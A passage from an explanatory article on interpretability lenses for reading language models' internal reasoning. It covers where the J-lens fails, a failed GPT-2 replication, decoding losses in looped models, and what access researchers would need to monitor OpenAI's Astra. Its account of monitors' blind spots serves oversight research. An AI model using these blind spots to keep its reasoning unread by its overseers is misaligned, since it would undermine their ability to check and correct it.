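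The lens leaves much of the computation unread. It returns single tokens, so it can miss concepts that take several, although Gurnee and colleagues describe extensions for longer phrases. Its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, and in the last few it switches to the word the model is about to write. Most of the model's features lie outside the J-space. The output is a ranked list of words, so it doesn't show how the words relate. For example, "secretly" and "trick" could describe the model's own plan or a plan it has detected in someone else's message.

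The evidence so far concerns mostly Claude, and the J-lens may not work equally well on models of every size. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that the logit lens did better than the J-lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium, where the J-lens was ahead at the remaining layer by a single rank. More data and further tuning did not change the outcome. Small models may lack the shared store of concepts that Gurnee and colleagues found in Claude, in which case a negative result on GPT-2 would be weak evidence about larger models. But GPT-2 is also much older and learned from different data, and this particular implementation may also be at fault. Tests on a family of models that differ only in size would help separate these explanations.

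Looped models are harder to read than the single pass through ordinary layers that Gurnee and colleagues studied. Wang and Reid's Jacobian lens failed at Ouro's loop boundaries and worked for only about two loops in Huginn. Huginn's training may explain the two-loop limit. The model settles to nearly the same final state wherever it starts, so a small change in an early loop has almost no effect at the end. If each loop halved the effect, less than a thousandth would remain after ten loops. The rescaling before the output matrix would enlarge what remained, but the directions that fade most slowly would then dominate the reading, whether or not the model was using them to reason. A lens that predicted the state two loops ahead and then decoded it separately might avoid some of this loss.

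### What outsiders would need to read Astra

Outside researchers can apply the J-lens to open models without the developer's help. *jspace-lenses* provides lenses for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, each already fitted on 1,000 prompts. The Llama lens has a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix for each of 32 layers, or about 537 million numbers in total. If Llama ran all its layers four times and each loop needed its own lens, the total would be about 2.1 billion, which is still manageable.

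Reading Astra's latent reasoning would require access that OpenAI does not give the public. Users of a closed model receive only its text. OpenAI has also deliberately hidden the raw chain of thought since o1-preview, its first reasoning model, partly to avoid pressure to train the chain to look acceptable. The table lists what each kind of work would require.

| Task | What researchers would need |
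|---|---|
| Use the logit lens | Hidden states after every loop, the final rescaling and the output matrix |
| Train a probe | Hidden states from many problems with known intermediate results |
| Fit a J-lens | Derivatives of the final state with respect to each layer in each loop |
| Test a reading | The ability to change a state partway through and continue the run |
| Test coverage | The number of loops for each token, and a way to change it |
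| Measure the effect of looping | A version of the model trained the same way without loops |

For most of this, OpenAI could keep the model's weights private by running researchers' code on its own computers and returning only the readings and the results of the edits. Researchers would still need to know which layers repeat, whether the text is fed in again at every loop, and whether the model rescales its state between loops, because each affects where a decoder is likely to fail. Pachocki hopes to combine monitoring of written reasoning with monitors that have direct access to a network's internal states, so OpenAI may build some of the necessary tools for its own use. The version without loops would cost the most because someone would have to train it. A smaller pair of models with the same design could serve as a first test, but the result might not hold at Astra's size.
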